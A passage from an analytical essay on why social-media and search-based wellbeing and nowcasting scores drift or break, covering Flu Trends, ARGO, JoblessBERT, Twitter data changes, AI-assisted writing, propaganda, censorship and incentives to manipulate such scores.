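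That is 87 significant results where chance would give about 52, so the results match chance less closely than the researchers suggest. But the same deaths appear in several of the groups, so one coincidence can produce several significant results. The pattern of the results is a better reason for doubt. The two largest correlations were for the same search term and the same group of people, but they had opposite signs (.56 at a lag of three months and −.51 at a lag of two). In the United States, more searches for suicide prevention came before higher suicide rates among older men, while more searches for "depression" came before lower rates in several groups.

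Part of the problem was that Google Trends, the public tool that supplies search volumes, gave different figures for the same request on different days. The differences were tiny for the United States but large for Austria and Switzerland, where some of the results changed when the researchers averaged the figures from ten days of requests.

The deeper problem is that researchers can't tell who is searching or why. Tran and colleagues cite evidence that most people who make suicide-related searches end up on entertainment pages. Others may be worried about a friend or following the news, and some people at risk may find help through the search, so a rise in searches could be a good sign. The study shows that the earlier correlations were poor grounds for a warning system, but it can't rule out a weak relation, because some of its series covered only about three years and weekly data might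 behave differently.

### Forecasts that keep using official figures

Flu Trends still contained useful information when its estimates were at their worst. Martin and colleagues noticed that although the level was far too high, the percentage change from one week to the next was informative. They took the CDC's preliminary figure for the previous week and adjusted it:

change in CDC figure = 0.65 × change in Google's estimate

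Suppose the CDC reported 4% last week, and Google's estimate has since risen from 8% to 10%, an increase of 25%. With a multiplier of 0.65, the new estimate is 4% × (1 + 0.65 × 0.25), or 4.65%. Google's inflated level drops out because the calculation uses only the percentage change. From 2010 to 2013, this method came within 10% of the final CDC figure in 17 of the 29 weeks with high flu activity. Repeating the CDC's previous figure did so in 12, and Google's own estimate in 2. Data available before the winter of 2012–13 would have given nearly the same multiplier, 0.66, so Google could have avoided most of the error. After the 2013 recalibration, however, the best multiplier was 1.1, so the correction needed checking too.

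ARGO, a flu model from researchers at Harvard, goes further. Yang, Santillana and Kou (2015), in *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO*, predict this week's flu from the CDC's earlier figures and from about 100 separate search queries:

flu this week = constant + Σ (weight × earlier CDC figure) + Σ (weight × query volume this week)

The model recalculates all its weights every week from the two most recent years of data. A penalty on large weights sets most of them to zero, so on average only 14 queries count in a given week. If a new search engine feature inflates the volume of one query, that query loses its weight once the CDC's reports show the mismatch.

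The researchers tested ARGO on data from March 2009 to July 2015, giving it only the CDC reports that would have been available each week. The table shows the typical error size, where 1 is the error from repeating the previous week's CDC figure.

| Method | Whole period | 2012–13 season |
|---|---|---|
| Google Flu Trends | 2.22 | 4.45 |
| CDC figures for the last three weeks | 0.96 | 1.19 |
| The same CDC figures plus Google Flu Trends | 0.91 | 1.28 |
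| ARGO | 0.61 | 0.69 |

Adding Flu Trends to recent CDC figures barely improved flu estimates, and in 2012–13 it made them worse. ARGO did much better because it could give each query its own weight. It still made mistakes when behavior changed suddenly, underestimating flu in the first week of the 2009 pandemic and missing the 2012–13 peak by a week, but it adjusted its weights soon afterwards.

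ARGO's six-year test was long for this field, but it used past data, and the researchers already knew how Flu Trends had failed. Yang and colleagues warn that an abrupt change to the search engine would still reduce ARGO's accuracy. ARGO also depends completely on CDC reports. Without new ones, it would have to keep its last set of weights and could develop the same gradual errors as Flu Trends.

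Staff at the US Federal Reserve did something similar for unemployment, training a neural network to recognize tweets about job loss. Aizenman, Brennan and colleagues (2023) report in *Measuring Job Loss during the Pandemic Recession in Real Time* that the resulting indicator helps predict official monthly flows into and out of unemployment, even when the prediction already uses weekly unemployment insurance claims. The results were strongest in the pandemic recession, when claims were a poor guide to job losses. The indicator can be computed from tweets alone, but the evidence that it works comes from official statistics and depends heavily on that one unusual period.

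JoblessBERT, the classifier that Lee and colleagues published in December 2025, has been tested in the most detail. It is a language model trained on 8,838 tweets, which people labeled in rounds. In each round, the researchers chose tweets according to how uncertain the current model was about them. When the finished classifier flags a tweet, it is right as often as the list of 75 phrases, but it finds 77% of disclosures instead of 29%, including slang that the list missed, such as "needa job".

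The researchers applied it to tweets by 31.5 million American users and calculated the share of active users who had disclosed being unemployed in the past seven days. They weighted the users by estimated age, gender and location to match the population. A forecasting model combined this index with past insurance claims and the consensus forecast. Over the two weeks before each official release, adding the index reduced the forecast error by 54%, or by 39% without the weights.

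In the week ending March 21, 2020, new unemployment claims jumped to 2.9 million. Two days before the week ended, the model without tweets predicted about 327,000 claims, while the model with JoblessBERT predicted 2.66 million. Past figures were almost useless because nothing like it had happened before, but people were already writing that they had lost their jobs. Text can also expose mistakes in official data. In May 2020 Connecticut reported nearly 299,000 claims for one week, but the index showed no such spike, and the state later corrected the figure to about 30,000.

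Lee and colleagues tested the model over 156 weeks, from 2020 to 2022. It improved the forecasts in all three years, most in 2020. But the Michigan index had also worked for about three years before it diverged from the claims, so a three-year test can't show that JoblessBERT would have kept working. This is hard to check because Twitter has restricted access to its data since 2023. The researchers call their work a proof of concept and expect any such model to need continual adaptation.

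JoblessBERT also relies on official figures, though less rigidly than ARGO. In ten cities where official claims appeared rarely or irregularly, its errors were similar to those in other cities. For these ten, the model still used statewide claims in place of the missing local ones. It could fill gaps in the official statistics, but Lee and colleagues did not test whether it would work without any.

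Welfare has no equivalent of the CDC's weekly report. If a national survey measured life satisfaction once a year, researchers would have about two chances to notice an error that lasted as long as the 108 weeks in which Flu Trends ran too high. An AI system that adjusted a policy every week would make 52 decisions between surveys, all based on a relation between text and life satisfaction that might have changed the day after the last survey.

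More frequent surveys would help, but the accuracy of a combined forecast would still be a poor guide to whether a system could learn from it. Much of that accuracy is due to one week usually resembling the last. Suppose a city's average life satisfaction was 7.0 in the latest survey, and the system has since closed a bus route. A model that mostly repeats the last survey will predict about 7.0 and usually be nearly right. Only the text could reveal the effect of the closure, and the model may have learned to give the text almost no weight.

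## Why the meaning of the signal changes over time

Between surveys, the people who maintain a wellbeing score have only the text, and they can't determine from it why the score changed.

### Three explanations for one rise

Suppose a town's text score is the share of posts that contain a happy word. Happy people use a happy word in 30% of their posts and unhappy people in 10%, and everyone who posts does so equally often. Last year half of the posters were happy, so the score was 20%. This year it is 22%. The table gives three possible explanations for the increase.

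| | Happy share of residents | Happy share of posters | Happy words in happy people's posts | Happy words in unhappy people's posts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | 50% | 50% | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| People are happier | 60% | 60% | 30% | 10% | 22% |
| Different people post | 50% | 60% | 30% | 10% | 22% |
| People write differently | 50% | 50% | 33% | 11% | 22% |

In general,

score = s × a + (1 − s) × b

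where s is the happy share of posters, and a and b are the rates at which happy and unhappy people use happy words. Researchers observe the score and want to know s, but a and b are also unknown. The score could even rise while the town became unhappier. If only 40% of residents and posters were happy, and the two rates had risen to 37% and 12%, the score would still be 22%.

Economists call this an identification problem, meaning that several explanations fit the data equally well, however much data there is. Counting more words doesn't solve it, because each new word adds one equation but two unknown rates, so 10 words give 10 equations and 21 unknowns. Researchers who use a model trained on old surveys get around the problem by assuming that the rates haven't changed since. Following the same users over time, as Kjell and colleagues propose, mostly rules out a change in who is posting,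 but those users may now write differently.

### Words change their meaning

Some emotional words have lost their emotional meaning. *Evolution of emotion semantics* (2021) compares the contexts in which English words appeared in the 1890s and the 1990s. "Surprise" hardly changed, but the words closest in use to "zest" changed from "relish" and "enjoyment" to "juice", "teaspoons" and "vinegar".

No text score has lasted close to a century, but smaller shifts in meaning appear sooner. Jaidka, Chhaya and Ungar (2018), in *Diachronic degradation of language models*, measured changes in word meaning on social media within a few years. They held the platform and its users constant, so new members can't explain the changes. News can also change a word's associations within weeks. In 2021, "Delta", already the name of an airline and a Greek letter, became the name of a coronavirus variant.

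Software trained on older text performs worse on newer text. *TimeLMs* (2022) tested how well language models predict words in tweets. A model trained on tweets up to early 2020 did as much as 13.68% worse on tweets from late 2021. *No Time Like the Present* (2022) studied software that decides which reader comments a moderator should remove. The software's F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, fell by up to 0.31 as the comments got newer, and the pandemic accounted for much of the drop.

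The loss was much smaller in the other direction. Software trained on recent comments did nearly as well on old ones, perhaps because news stories build on earlier stories and keep their vocabulary. If the same is true of wellbeing, a model trained today would measure how people felt last year more accurately than how they feel next year. That would suit a historian studying a past flood, but a system that acts on the score always has to measure how people feel after the model was trained.

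Neither task is the same as measuring mood, and the most relevant test had more encouraging results. *A Systematic Analysis on the Temporal Generalization of Language Models* (Ushio and Camacho-Collados, 2024) tested several models on five tasks with tweets from later periods. Performance fell consistently in detecting hate speech and in recognizing the names of people and things, but it did not fall significantly in classifying tweets as positive or negative. This makes sense, since new names appear constantly while most words for feeling good or bad stay in use.

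So the software will probably still be able to recognize cheerful tweets for some years, but tests of classification accuracy don't show whether those tweets still come from cheerful people. In the table's last row, even a perfect classifier would measure a rise from 20% to 22%.

### Who is posting

Facebook noticed the effect of new members early on. Laurel Papworth's *Facebook*, a blog post about the company's Gross National Happiness index, quotes Facebook's explanation that positive and negative words were both becoming less common because, as the site grew, its users and the ways they used status updates became more varied. The company said this was why the index used the difference between the positive and negative scores.

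Subtracting the negative score from the positive score removes the problem only if both fall by the same amount. Suppose again that positive words usually make up 5% of the text, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and negative words 2%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. New members who mostly post about practical matters, such as car-sharing, reduce both shares by a tenth, to 4.5% and 1.8%. The positive share is now one standard deviation below normal and the negative share two below, so the index is −1 − (−2) = +1. Facebook users would appear to have become happier because new members were posting about practical matters.

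One remedy is to track a fixed list of users. The British Twittersphere Observatory measured how often the same 49,982 people in the UK tweeted words of anger, anxiety and sadness, and averaged the frequencies across users. New members couldn't affect its figures. But the people on a fixed list get older, and some stop posting. If the unhappiest users stop first, the average for those who remain will improve.

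Departures became a bigger concern after Elon Musk bought Twitter (now X) in late 2022. Soon after the purchase, Kjell and colleagues warned that some users might leave in protest while others joined because of their politics. According to the political science website PoliSciData, *The Vibes Are Off* (Bisbee and Munger, 2024) found that academics were less active on Twitter after the takeover. Those with verified accounts cut back more on new tweets and quote tweets than on replies and retweets. Many scores leave out retweets to limit the effect of bots. Such a score would therefore have lost more of these academics' contribution than a count of active accounts would suggest.

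Times Higher Education's *X's Altmetric hegemony 'ending', with Bluesky 'clear alternative'* (2025) reports that some universities have left X, particularly since Musk backed Donald Trump in the 2024 election. It describes a study of almost 15,000 publications in which Bluesky, a rival platform, matched X's engagement with research. Academics are a small and unusual group, so this is weak evidence of how many ordinary users have left, but it does show that people may leave for political reasons. Supporters of a losing party tend to be gloomy after an election. If they also leave X, a wellbeing score based on its posts could rise while many people are unhappy.

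### Changes the platform makes

Twitter also changed the data itself, sometimes without telling anyone. In June 2018 the Hedonometer's team noticed that its happiness series seemed to have become more erratic since 2016, and that the usual weekly rhythm of happy Saturdays and sad Tuesdays was fading. *Long-term word frequency dynamics derived from Twitter are corrupted* (Dodds, Minot and colleagues, 2020) describes what they found when they investigated.

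They compared each day's frequencies for all the words on their list with those from a day, a week and a year earlier. The daily and weekly comparisons looked plausible, but the yearly ones contained sudden jumps, several of them between late 2012 and 2014, that matched no event in the news and no change in the number of tweets.

The team found a clue in how often the Dutch word "niet" ("not") appeared in their supposedly English data. It had been fairly common, but its frequency went up and down several times in late 2012 and 2013, then stayed about a hundred times lower for over three years before jumping back up in late 2016. The team had been accepting any tweet that Twitter did not label as being in another language. Twitter had evidently switched its language-detection software on and off or replaced it, and each change let Dutch tweets in or kept them out.

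To find other affected words, the researchers calculated how much each word's frequency had jumped at the same five moments and in the same directions as "niet". They removed the 1,192 words, out of 10,222, whose average jump was at least two standard deviations above zero. Most of the worst-affected words were foreign, but they included "hahaha", which people write in many languages. Two English words, "weather" and "channel", had also been unusually common for about a year, and the researchers never found out exactly why.

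The team had not noticed these jumps in the happiness score. This is partly reassuring, because it suggests that an average over thousands of words can withstand a good deal of corruption. But most users of the Hedonometer saw only the happiness score, and they could not tell from it that more than a tenth of the words behind it were unreliable. Kjell and colleagues expect such changes to affect scores less when they are averaged by person. A well-chosen list of English-speaking users would certainly have kept out most of the Dutch text.

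Twitter announced other changes, such as raising the maximum length of a tweet from 140 characters to 280 on November 7, 2017. Gligorić, Anderson and West (2018), in *How Constraints Affect Content*, compared tweets of 136 to 140 characters from just before and just after the change, with the same number from each user. People had often squeezed such tweets to fit the old limit. Once they no longer needed to, the average number of abbreviations per tweet fell from 0.17 to 0.13, and contractions of words like "have" and "not" fell from 0.53 to 0.44. Tweets of 91 to 100 characters, which the old limit had not affected, showed only one significant change in style, so a general shift in how people wrote can't explain most of the difference.

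These details can affect a program that counts fixed phrases. In the longer tweets, "I am" became about 18% more common and "I'm" about 11% less common. A program that counted "I am sad" but not "I'm sad" could have registered a small rise in sadness, at least among tweets near the old limit.

*Anticipated versus Actual Effects of Platform Design Change* (Gligorić, Częstochowska and colleagues, 2022) cites research which found that political tweets also became more polite and less uncivil when users had more room. Twitter raised its character limit in November 2017, so a city that introduced a new policy that month and tracked the tone of its residents' tweets might have credited the policy with the change.

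Correcting for the change once would not be enough, because users adapted to the new limit gradually. Gligorić and colleagues followed a 1% sample of tweets until October 2019. At first, users behaved much as Twitter's engineers had predicted from past tweets, and few needed the full 280 characters. Over time, more of them filled the new limit and shortened their wording to fit it, as they had with the old one. The limit also stayed at 140 for Japanese, Korean and Chinese, so in a comparison between Britain and Japan, only the British data would contain a break.

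Tweets with coordinates became less common after Twitter redesigned its mobile app in 2015. For this reason, *The triumphs and tragedies of fandom* (Kollrack, Arnold and colleagues, 2026), a study of American football fans by the Hedonometer's laboratory, used tweets from 2011 to 2014. The county figures in the Human Flourishing Geographic Index come from located tweets posted between 2013 and 2023, so their trends span the redesign, when the group of people willing to share their location may have changed.

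### Losing the data

Researchers can also lose access to the text. On February 2, 2023, Twitter announced that it would end free access to its data a week later. *Twitter API Changes Set to Disrupt Public Interest Research* (Hendrix, 2023) quotes Libby Hemphill of the University of Michigan, who called a week's notice "ridiculous" because researchers can't rewrite their software or raise money that fast.

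Until then, according to *Auditing the Compliance and Enforcement of Twitter's Advertising Policy* (2023), anyone could collect two million recent tweets a month for free, and research institutions could search the whole archive. The new basic plan offered 15,000 tweets a month for $200. The Hedonometer had been receiving a tenth of all public tweets, or about 50 million a day going by the volume on its website, which is 15,000 tweets about every 26 seconds. Larger quantities cost $42,000 a month. 9to5Mac's *Delete Twitter data, or pay $42K/month, company tells academics* reports that Twitter told researchers who had used the 10% feed to pay this or delete the data they had collected.

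The feed behind the Hedonometer ran from September 2008 to June 2023, according to Kollrack and colleagues. The Hedonometer website's FAQ, evidently written earlier, still describes the feed as its current source. The laboratory continues to apply the word list to old tweets, as in the football study, but it can't use that feed to measure how Twitter's users feel today. The British observatory's figures stop on March 23, 2023.

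*RIP Twitter API* (Murtfeldt, Paik and colleagues, 2024) counted 33,306 studies based on Twitter data between 2006 and 2024. The number published each year had grown by a median of 25% annually, but it fell by 13% after Twitter began to charge for data access. Murtfeldt, Paik and colleagues expect a further decline, because much of the research published in 2024 probably used tweets collected before the change. Reddit soon restricted free access too (*Post-Post-API Age*, 2025).

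Some researchers have moved to another platform. *CognitiveSky* (Chhetri, Dutta and Das, 2025) tracks sentiment and emotion on Bluesky, which still makes its posts available. But a Bluesky score of 6.1 can't simply continue a Twitter series that ended at 6.0, because the users and their writing habits are different. When national statisticians replace a survey, they usually run the old and new versions side by side for a while to measure the gap between them. A week is too short for that, and Bluesky had few users in early 2023.

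Old data aren't completely stable either. Bastos (2025), in *Transparent and Accountable Platforms with Open APIs*, reports that at one time users and Twitter were deleting more than 15% of the public stream. Twitter's rules did not let researchers share complete datasets, so they shared lists of identification numbers, which others could use to download only the tweets that had not been deleted. Suppose 20 of 100 tweets on some day are gloomy, and people later delete 10 of these and 5 of the others. Anyone who downloads that day's tweets again will find that 10 of 85, or about 12%, are gloomy. Researchers can still go back to the weeks before a disaster, but if people tend to delete what they wrote in a bad mood, the past will look happier than it was.

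### Searches

Search data have the same identification problem, and Google Trends has other problems too. It uses a sample of searches, which is one reason Tran and colleagues got different figures for the same request on different days. It also reports each query on a relative scale, where 100 is the peak in the requested period. Suppose searches for "lonely" peak at 100 in January. In April, a television series called *Lonely* comes out, and searches for the word reach twice their January level. If a researcher downloads the data again in May, January's figure will be 50. A model trained on the original scale would then estimate much less loneliness in January, even though the searches made that month had not changed.

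The search engine also affects what people type. Autocomplete suggests endings for a half-written query, and a person who meant to search for "feeling tired" may accept "feeling tired all the time" because it tops the list. If the company changes the suggestions, search counts change across all users at once, as probably happened with flu searches.

The move from search engines to chatbots could cause a larger break in the data. Google Trends measures a query's share of all searches, so the result depends on which questions move first. In a city where people make a million searches a week, for example, 2,000 of them, or 0.2%, might be about debt advice. If 200,000 searches for recipes and homework help move to chatbots, debt advice rises to 0.25% of the remaining 800,000, and money worries appear to have increased by a quarter. If half of the people with debt questions then start asking a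 chatbot too, the share falls to about 0.13%, and the worries seem to have eased.

People may well move their personal questions from search engines to chatbots sooner than their other questions, because a chatbot can ask about the details and reply. Those personal questions are the most important ones for measuring wellbeing. Researchers outside the chatbot companies can't track them after the move, because the companies don't publish anything like Google Trends for private conversations.

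### Text written with AI

A growing amount of online text comes partly or wholly from language models. Some of it comes from automated accounts whose owners want to influence others, but a welfare score based on this text can change even when no one is trying to influence anything. For example, a woman who hasn't slept properly for three nights might write an angry post about it and ask an assistant to tidy it up. If she then publishes a polite request for sleep tips, the score may rise even though she is sleeping no better.

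Experimental evidence suggests that AI help pushes language in this direction. Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, found that people's messages contained more positive emotional language when they could send replies suggested by an algorithm. The participants were chatting with one another, so the effect on public posts may differ. Suggesting short replies is also a simpler kind of help than rewriting a paragraph.

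Even a modest effect from AI help could matter, because the Hedonometer's score moves so little. As a hypothetical example, if 30% of posts involved AI help, and the help raised each post's score by 0.2 on the nine-point scale, the average would rise by 0.06. That is about two thirds of the drop between New Year's Day 2019 and the day after. The rise would also be gradual, over months or years, so it would look like a real improvement in people's lives.

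Averaging by person and removing bots, the usual corrections, don't help here. They limit the influence of accounts that post constantly and of automated accounts, but the woman with insomnia is a real person who posts once a day. Following a fixed list of users for years wouldn't help either, because her writing would still change on the day she started using the assistant. If young or well-paid people adopt such tools sooner, the places where they live will seem to improve faster than others.

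### How often to retrain

Kjell and colleagues think that models may need retraining about every decade as language and culture change. Jaidka and colleagues found some support for a long interval: their model trained on data from 2012–2013 was only a little worse at predicting life satisfaction in 2015–2016 than one trained on the later data. But after only three years, the older model explained about a quarter less of the variance than the newer one. Jaidka and colleagues expect the relation between language and wellbeing to keep changing.

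A loss of this size is tolerable for a map, but the test misses the kind of drift that matters most for a trend. A correlation across counties depends only on how they compare with one another. If people everywhere started to use 10% more happy words without being any happier, every county's score would rise by about a tenth, and so would the national average. The model would still pass the test, because the correlation with the survey would stay the same.

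How much of this drift is acceptable depends on the size of the change people want to detect. Life evaluation among under-25s in the United States and three other English-speaking countries fell by an average of roughly 0.05 steps a year. If the text score had drifted upward at the same rate, it would have hidden the whole decline.

Such a drift takes time to detect, even with regular surveys. Suppose a country asks 1,000 people the ladder question each year, and their answers have a standard deviation of 2.2 steps. The survey average then has a typical error of 0.07. The survey used to calibrate the text score had the same error, so the gap between the score and a new survey has to reach about 0.2 before anyone can be reasonably sure it isn't noise. If the gap grows by 0.05 a year, that takes four years, or a little over one year with 10,000 respondents per survey. Ten years between retrainings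 is therefore too long for a score meant to show trends, but retraining every month on a small survey would mostly add the survey's noise to the score.

Retraining also has to use new survey answers. Ushio and Camacho-Collados found that giving language models more text from the later period did not make them better at handling it. Even if a model learns from new text what "delta" has come to mean, that text can't show whether people who write cheerfully are still satisfied with their lives.

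A score needs to be recalibrated as soon as a sudden break occurs, such as a longer character limit or new language-detection software, so a fixed schedule is not enough. The score's owners would first have to notice the break, and the Hedonometer's team took more than five years to discover the changes that began in late 2012.

Each retraining also creates a small break in the series, because the new model gives different scores to the same posts. Researchers can fix this by rescoring the old posts with the new model and recalculating the whole series. Those who deleted the tweets they had collected in 2023, as Twitter had told them to, can no longer do this.

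## How people, companies and governments can move the score

Twitter's language filters and Google's search suggestions changed scores by accident. People can also change a score on purpose, and how hard they try depends on what they stand to gain. Nobody seems to have manipulated Google Flu Trends, presumably because nobody would have gained from a false flu estimate. But once political campaigns and companies knew that journalists were watching Twitter, they tried to make their candidates or products trend there.

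An accurate score can become less accurate once it is used to make decisions, because people then have more reason to manipulate it. Suppose a town could raise its wellbeing score by a tenth of a point for $5,000. If only academics look at the score, the town would be wasting its money. But if the score proves so accurate that the state uses it to award grants, and a tenth of a point brings in $50,000, the town would come out $45,000 ahead.

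### Adding text

Advertisers add cheerful text to social media without caring about welfare scores. *Vaporous Marketing* (Clark, Jones and colleagues, 2015) collected about 850,000 tweets from 2012 to 2014 that mentioned e-cigarettes, classed about 80% of them as automated or promotional, and scored the tweets from 2013 on the Hedonometer's nine-point scale. People's own tweets averaged 5.84 and the automated ones 6.17, because advertisements use words like "best", "win" and "discount" more often, and "hate" and "stupid" less often. With the words "free" and "trial" included, the automated tweets averaged 6.59.

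A score based on all of that year's e-cigarette tweets would have been roughly 6.1 to 6.5, and would mostly have measured the tone of advertisements. The effect on a whole platform would be smaller, because this topic attracted an unusual amount of spam. People's own tweets about e-cigarettes fell to 5.77 in 2014. To hide a fall of that size, advertisements scoring 6.17 would have to grow from nothing to about 18% of the scored words. Someone trying to raise the score, rather than sell e-cigarettes as these advertisers were, could do it with only about 3% of the scored words by posting little except words rated around 8.

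Governments add text too. In 2014 an anonymous blogger published emails from the internet propaganda office of Zhanggong, a Chinese district of about 468,000 people. *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2017) identified 43,757 social media posts in those emails that the authorities had passed off as the opinions of ordinary people. Nearly all came from government offices. About 80% were cheerleading, such as patriotic slogans and praise for revolutionary heroes, and almost none argued with critics.

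King and colleagues estimate that officials across China wrote about 448 million such posts in 2013. This assumes that other places produced as many per internet user as Zhanggong did, so the total is much less certain than the content. About 212 million of the posts would have appeared on commercial platforms, among some 80 billion posts in all, or about one in 380. (King and colleagues give one in 178, which is the result if all 448 million are counted.)

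The study of the Zhanggong posts did not measure happiness, but cheerful posts would presumably raise a national score. Over a whole year the effect would be negligible, since the score would rise by less than 0.003 even if each fabricated post scored a full point above the average. But the Zhanggong posts came in bursts, some of them just after riots or an explosion. If a tenth of the year's fabricated posts on commercial sites appeared on one day, they would make up about a tenth of that day's posts and raise its score by about 0.1. That is slightly more than the Hedonometer's drop after New Year's Day 2019, and the rise could come on a day when people had good reason to be upset.

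Some of these posts might raise a score from a simple word list less than one from a language model. The largest burst, of more than 18,000 posts, praised martyrs and their sacrifices around the festival when Chinese families tend their ancestors' graves. A word list would probably count words about death and sacrifice as unhappy. A language model would be more likely to recognize the posts as praise and score them as positive.

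### Removing text and changing what people see

Raising a score can take fewer deletions than additions. Suppose 600 of a city's emotional posts in one week are cheerful and 400 are gloomy, so 60% are cheerful. To raise this to 75%, someone could add 600 cheerful posts or delete 200 gloomy ones.

In September 2025 China's internet regulator began a two-month campaign to "rectify negative emotions", according to Capital Business' *China launches campaign to keep killjoys off the internet* (2025). Its targets included posts claiming that hard work or studying is useless. Index on Censorship describes this as part of a recent shift from policing only dissent to policing gloom as well. King and colleagues report that Chinese censors used to allow much criticism of officials and mainly stopped discussions that could bring crowds onto the streets. Most everyday complaints would have survived that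 kind of censorship, but a campaign against pessimism removes the posts that a wellbeing score needs to detect unhappiness.

Cowhig (2026), in *2026: PRC Net Censors Took Down 828 Million Items*, translates an article in which the head of the regulator reports that 828 million items were removed and 170 million accounts acted against in 2021–2025. These figures cover everything the regulator considers illegal or undesirable, and it is unknown how much of that was complaints. Closing an account also prevents whatever its owner would have written later. Haime (2026), in *Keeping China's Labor Misery Off the Record*, describes a wave of labor arrests and closures of specialist outlets and social media accounts, and concludes that the leadership wants to keep people from speaking up about economic pain.

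A year after the campaign, Chinese social media was rapidly growing darker, according to Yuan (2026), *Çin'de ekonomik kriz karamsarlığı büyütürken, sosyal medya hızla kararıyor*, a New York Times column in Turkish translation. One of the most popular recent videos on Bilibili was about surviving while homeless. But people may complain in ways that software misreads. Νιάκα (2026), in *Μαύρο χιούμορ και έμμεση αμφισβήτηση κατακλύζουν τα social media της Κίνας*, a Greek news report, describes black humor and indirect criticism. If a man who has just lost his job writes "Another wonderful day for the economy", a word list will score the post as happy.

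Fear can have the same effect as deletion. *China bans 11 online activities under tighter rules to curb rumours, cyberbullies* (Zheng, 2026) reports that police punished two people for trolling a village official over "gold" earrings. Others who hear of the case may decide not to complain about their own officials. Researchers can save some posts before censors delete them, but not complaints that people were too afraid to write. A milder version could occur in any city that announces it is measuring residents' mood, if some residents move their complaints to private chats.

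A platform can also change which posts people see without removing any. Egypt Independent reports that the regulator disciplined three large platforms, including Weibo, over celebrity trivia in their trending topics, and that the campaign against pessimism also covered trending topics. Suppose one in 100 people who see a thread about layoffs adds their own story. If the platform stops promoting the thread and its audience falls from 100,000 to 10,000, 900 fewer stories get written. Readers might also feel better because they see less bad news, so some of the rise in the score would reflect a real improvement, but the score alone can't show how much.

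### Sincere campaigns

A score can rise without deception when many people write something cheerful at the same time. Xu (2026), in *AI-inferred expressed well-being and collective-action discourse*, analyzed 364,118 Twitter posts about four recurring climate campaigns, including Earth Day and Earth Hour. The data cover 19 yearly runs of these campaigns between 2010 and 2022. Xu added up the weights of the words in each post that appeared on a happiness list, and counted the post as happy if the total was above zero. The daily score was the share of campaign posts that counted as happy, not a level of happiness or a share of people.

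This share was 9.02 percentage points higher during the events than in the 30 days before them, after adjustment for the year, the day of the week and the number of posts. The estimate stayed between 8.43 and 9.04 when Xu left out retweets, gave each author equal weight or removed duplicated text.

The result is less certain than those checks suggest. With only 19 occasions to compare, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.32 to 16.73 points. The result is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested, and it narrowly misses significance (p = .057) under a method designed for small numbers of groups. A simple comparison of each event with the month before it gives a smaller rise of 4.94 points, but with stronger statistical support. Happy wording probably became more common during the events, but the size of the increase is quite uncertain.

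Xu does not claim that anyone felt happier, and did not ask any of the writers how they felt. The study's checks were to compare its word list with two others and to have two language models label a sample of posts. Some of the extra happy posts may simply have wished people a happy Earth Day. The effect on a whole platform would also be far smaller, since every post in the study was about one of the campaigns. If such posts made up 1% of a day's total, a rise of nine points among them would add 0.09 points overall.

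Calls for action became less common as happy wording spread. The share of posts with words for personal, political or policy action fell by 10.75 percentage points during the events. An official who judged a climate campaign by its happiness score would call this a success, but the organizers might not.

### When reporting distress pays

People who expect help in return for reporting distress have a reason to report more of it. Suppose a state divides a $1 million budget between two towns, Easton and Weston, in proportion to the number of residents who post about being in difficulty. In Easton 120 people are in difficulty, and in Weston 80. If half of them post about it in each town, the counts are 60 and 40, so Easton gets $600,000 and Weston $400,000, which matches the actual need.

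Weston's mayor then asks residents to tell the world how hard life is. All 80 people in difficulty now post, and 40 others exaggerate, for a total of 120. After a similar appeal in Easton, 180 people would post, including all 120 in difficulty and 60 others. The table shows how much each town would receive.

| | Weston makes no appeal | Weston appeals |
|---|---|---|
| Easton makes no appeal | Easton $600,000, Weston $400,000 | Easton $333,000, Weston $667,000 |
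| Easton appeals | Easton $818,000, Weston $182,000 | Easton $600,000, Weston $400,000 |

Each town gets more money by appealing, whatever the other does, so both will probably appeal. The money is then divided as before, minus the cost of the appeals. But the number of people reporting distress has risen from 100 to 300 while nobody's life has changed, so anyone following the score over time would think there was a crisis. The division is fair again only because the two appeals worked equally well. If most of Easton's residents were too old or ill to post, Weston would keep the extra money.

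Of the 200 additional people who post, 100 really are in difficulty and had kept quiet before. An appeal can therefore reveal more hidden distress and add exaggeration at the same time, and readers can't tell from the text alone how much of each there is.

Officials whose superiors judge them by residents' welfare have the opposite incentive, to make residents sound happy. King and colleagues note that online criticism can help China's central government manage local leaders, which gives those leaders a reason to want less of it. If the state used one text score both to distribute aid and to evaluate mayors, a mayor might want residents to sound unhappy before the budget is set but happy before the evaluation.

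These arguments are based on incentives, and people have the same incentives to manipulate surveys. But a survey that selects 1,000 people at random is harder to manipulate, because a mayor doesn't know which residents to coach. A text score lacks this protection, since anyone with an account can post text that counts toward it.

### Defenses, and what language models change

Kjell and colleagues, who defend text scores, recommend limiting the influence of bots by averaging by person, weighting the sample, leaving out retweets, and detecting and removing bots. Weighting should help because software that estimates age and gender from posts tends to place bots near the average on both. A sample with many bots therefore has too many users who seem average, and weighting reduces their influence.

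These defenses suited the bots of the 2010s. Clark, Williams and colleagues (2015), in *Sifting Robotic from Organic Text*, built a detector that uses only an account's text. It looks at how many links the account posts, how quickly it introduces new words, and how much its tweets differ from one another. For two tweets, the difference is

(combined length − 2 × length of the text they share, in order) / combined length

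For example, "I love Twitter" and "I love to spam" have 14 characters each and share the eight characters of "I love t", so their difference is (28 − 16)/28, or 0.43. Bots that fill in a template score low. Among 1,000 accounts from 2014 that people had labeled by hand, the detector caught 90% of the automated accounts and wrongly flagged 5% of the human ones. It did worse on a larger set with less reliable labels, catching 86% of the automated accounts and wrongly flagging 22% of the human ones.

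All three signals depend on bots being repetitive or full of links. A language model can give each of a thousand accounts its own job, family, vocabulary and worries, and none of them needs to post a link. Kjell and colleagues mentioned in 2023 that such models might make bots harder to recognize. Clark and colleagues had already found accounts that copied human text to escape the limits of a template, and expected that researchers would need to combine methods as bots evolved. We therefore can't assume that their 90% is the share a detector would catch today.

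Regulators have started to treat AI-made content as a practical problem. China Media Project lists a three-month Chinese campaign, begun in June 2025, that required platforms to label synthetic content and be able to detect it. The campaign does not show that detection works. A detector strict enough to catch every fake account might also remove real people who write with an assistant, like the woman with insomnia.

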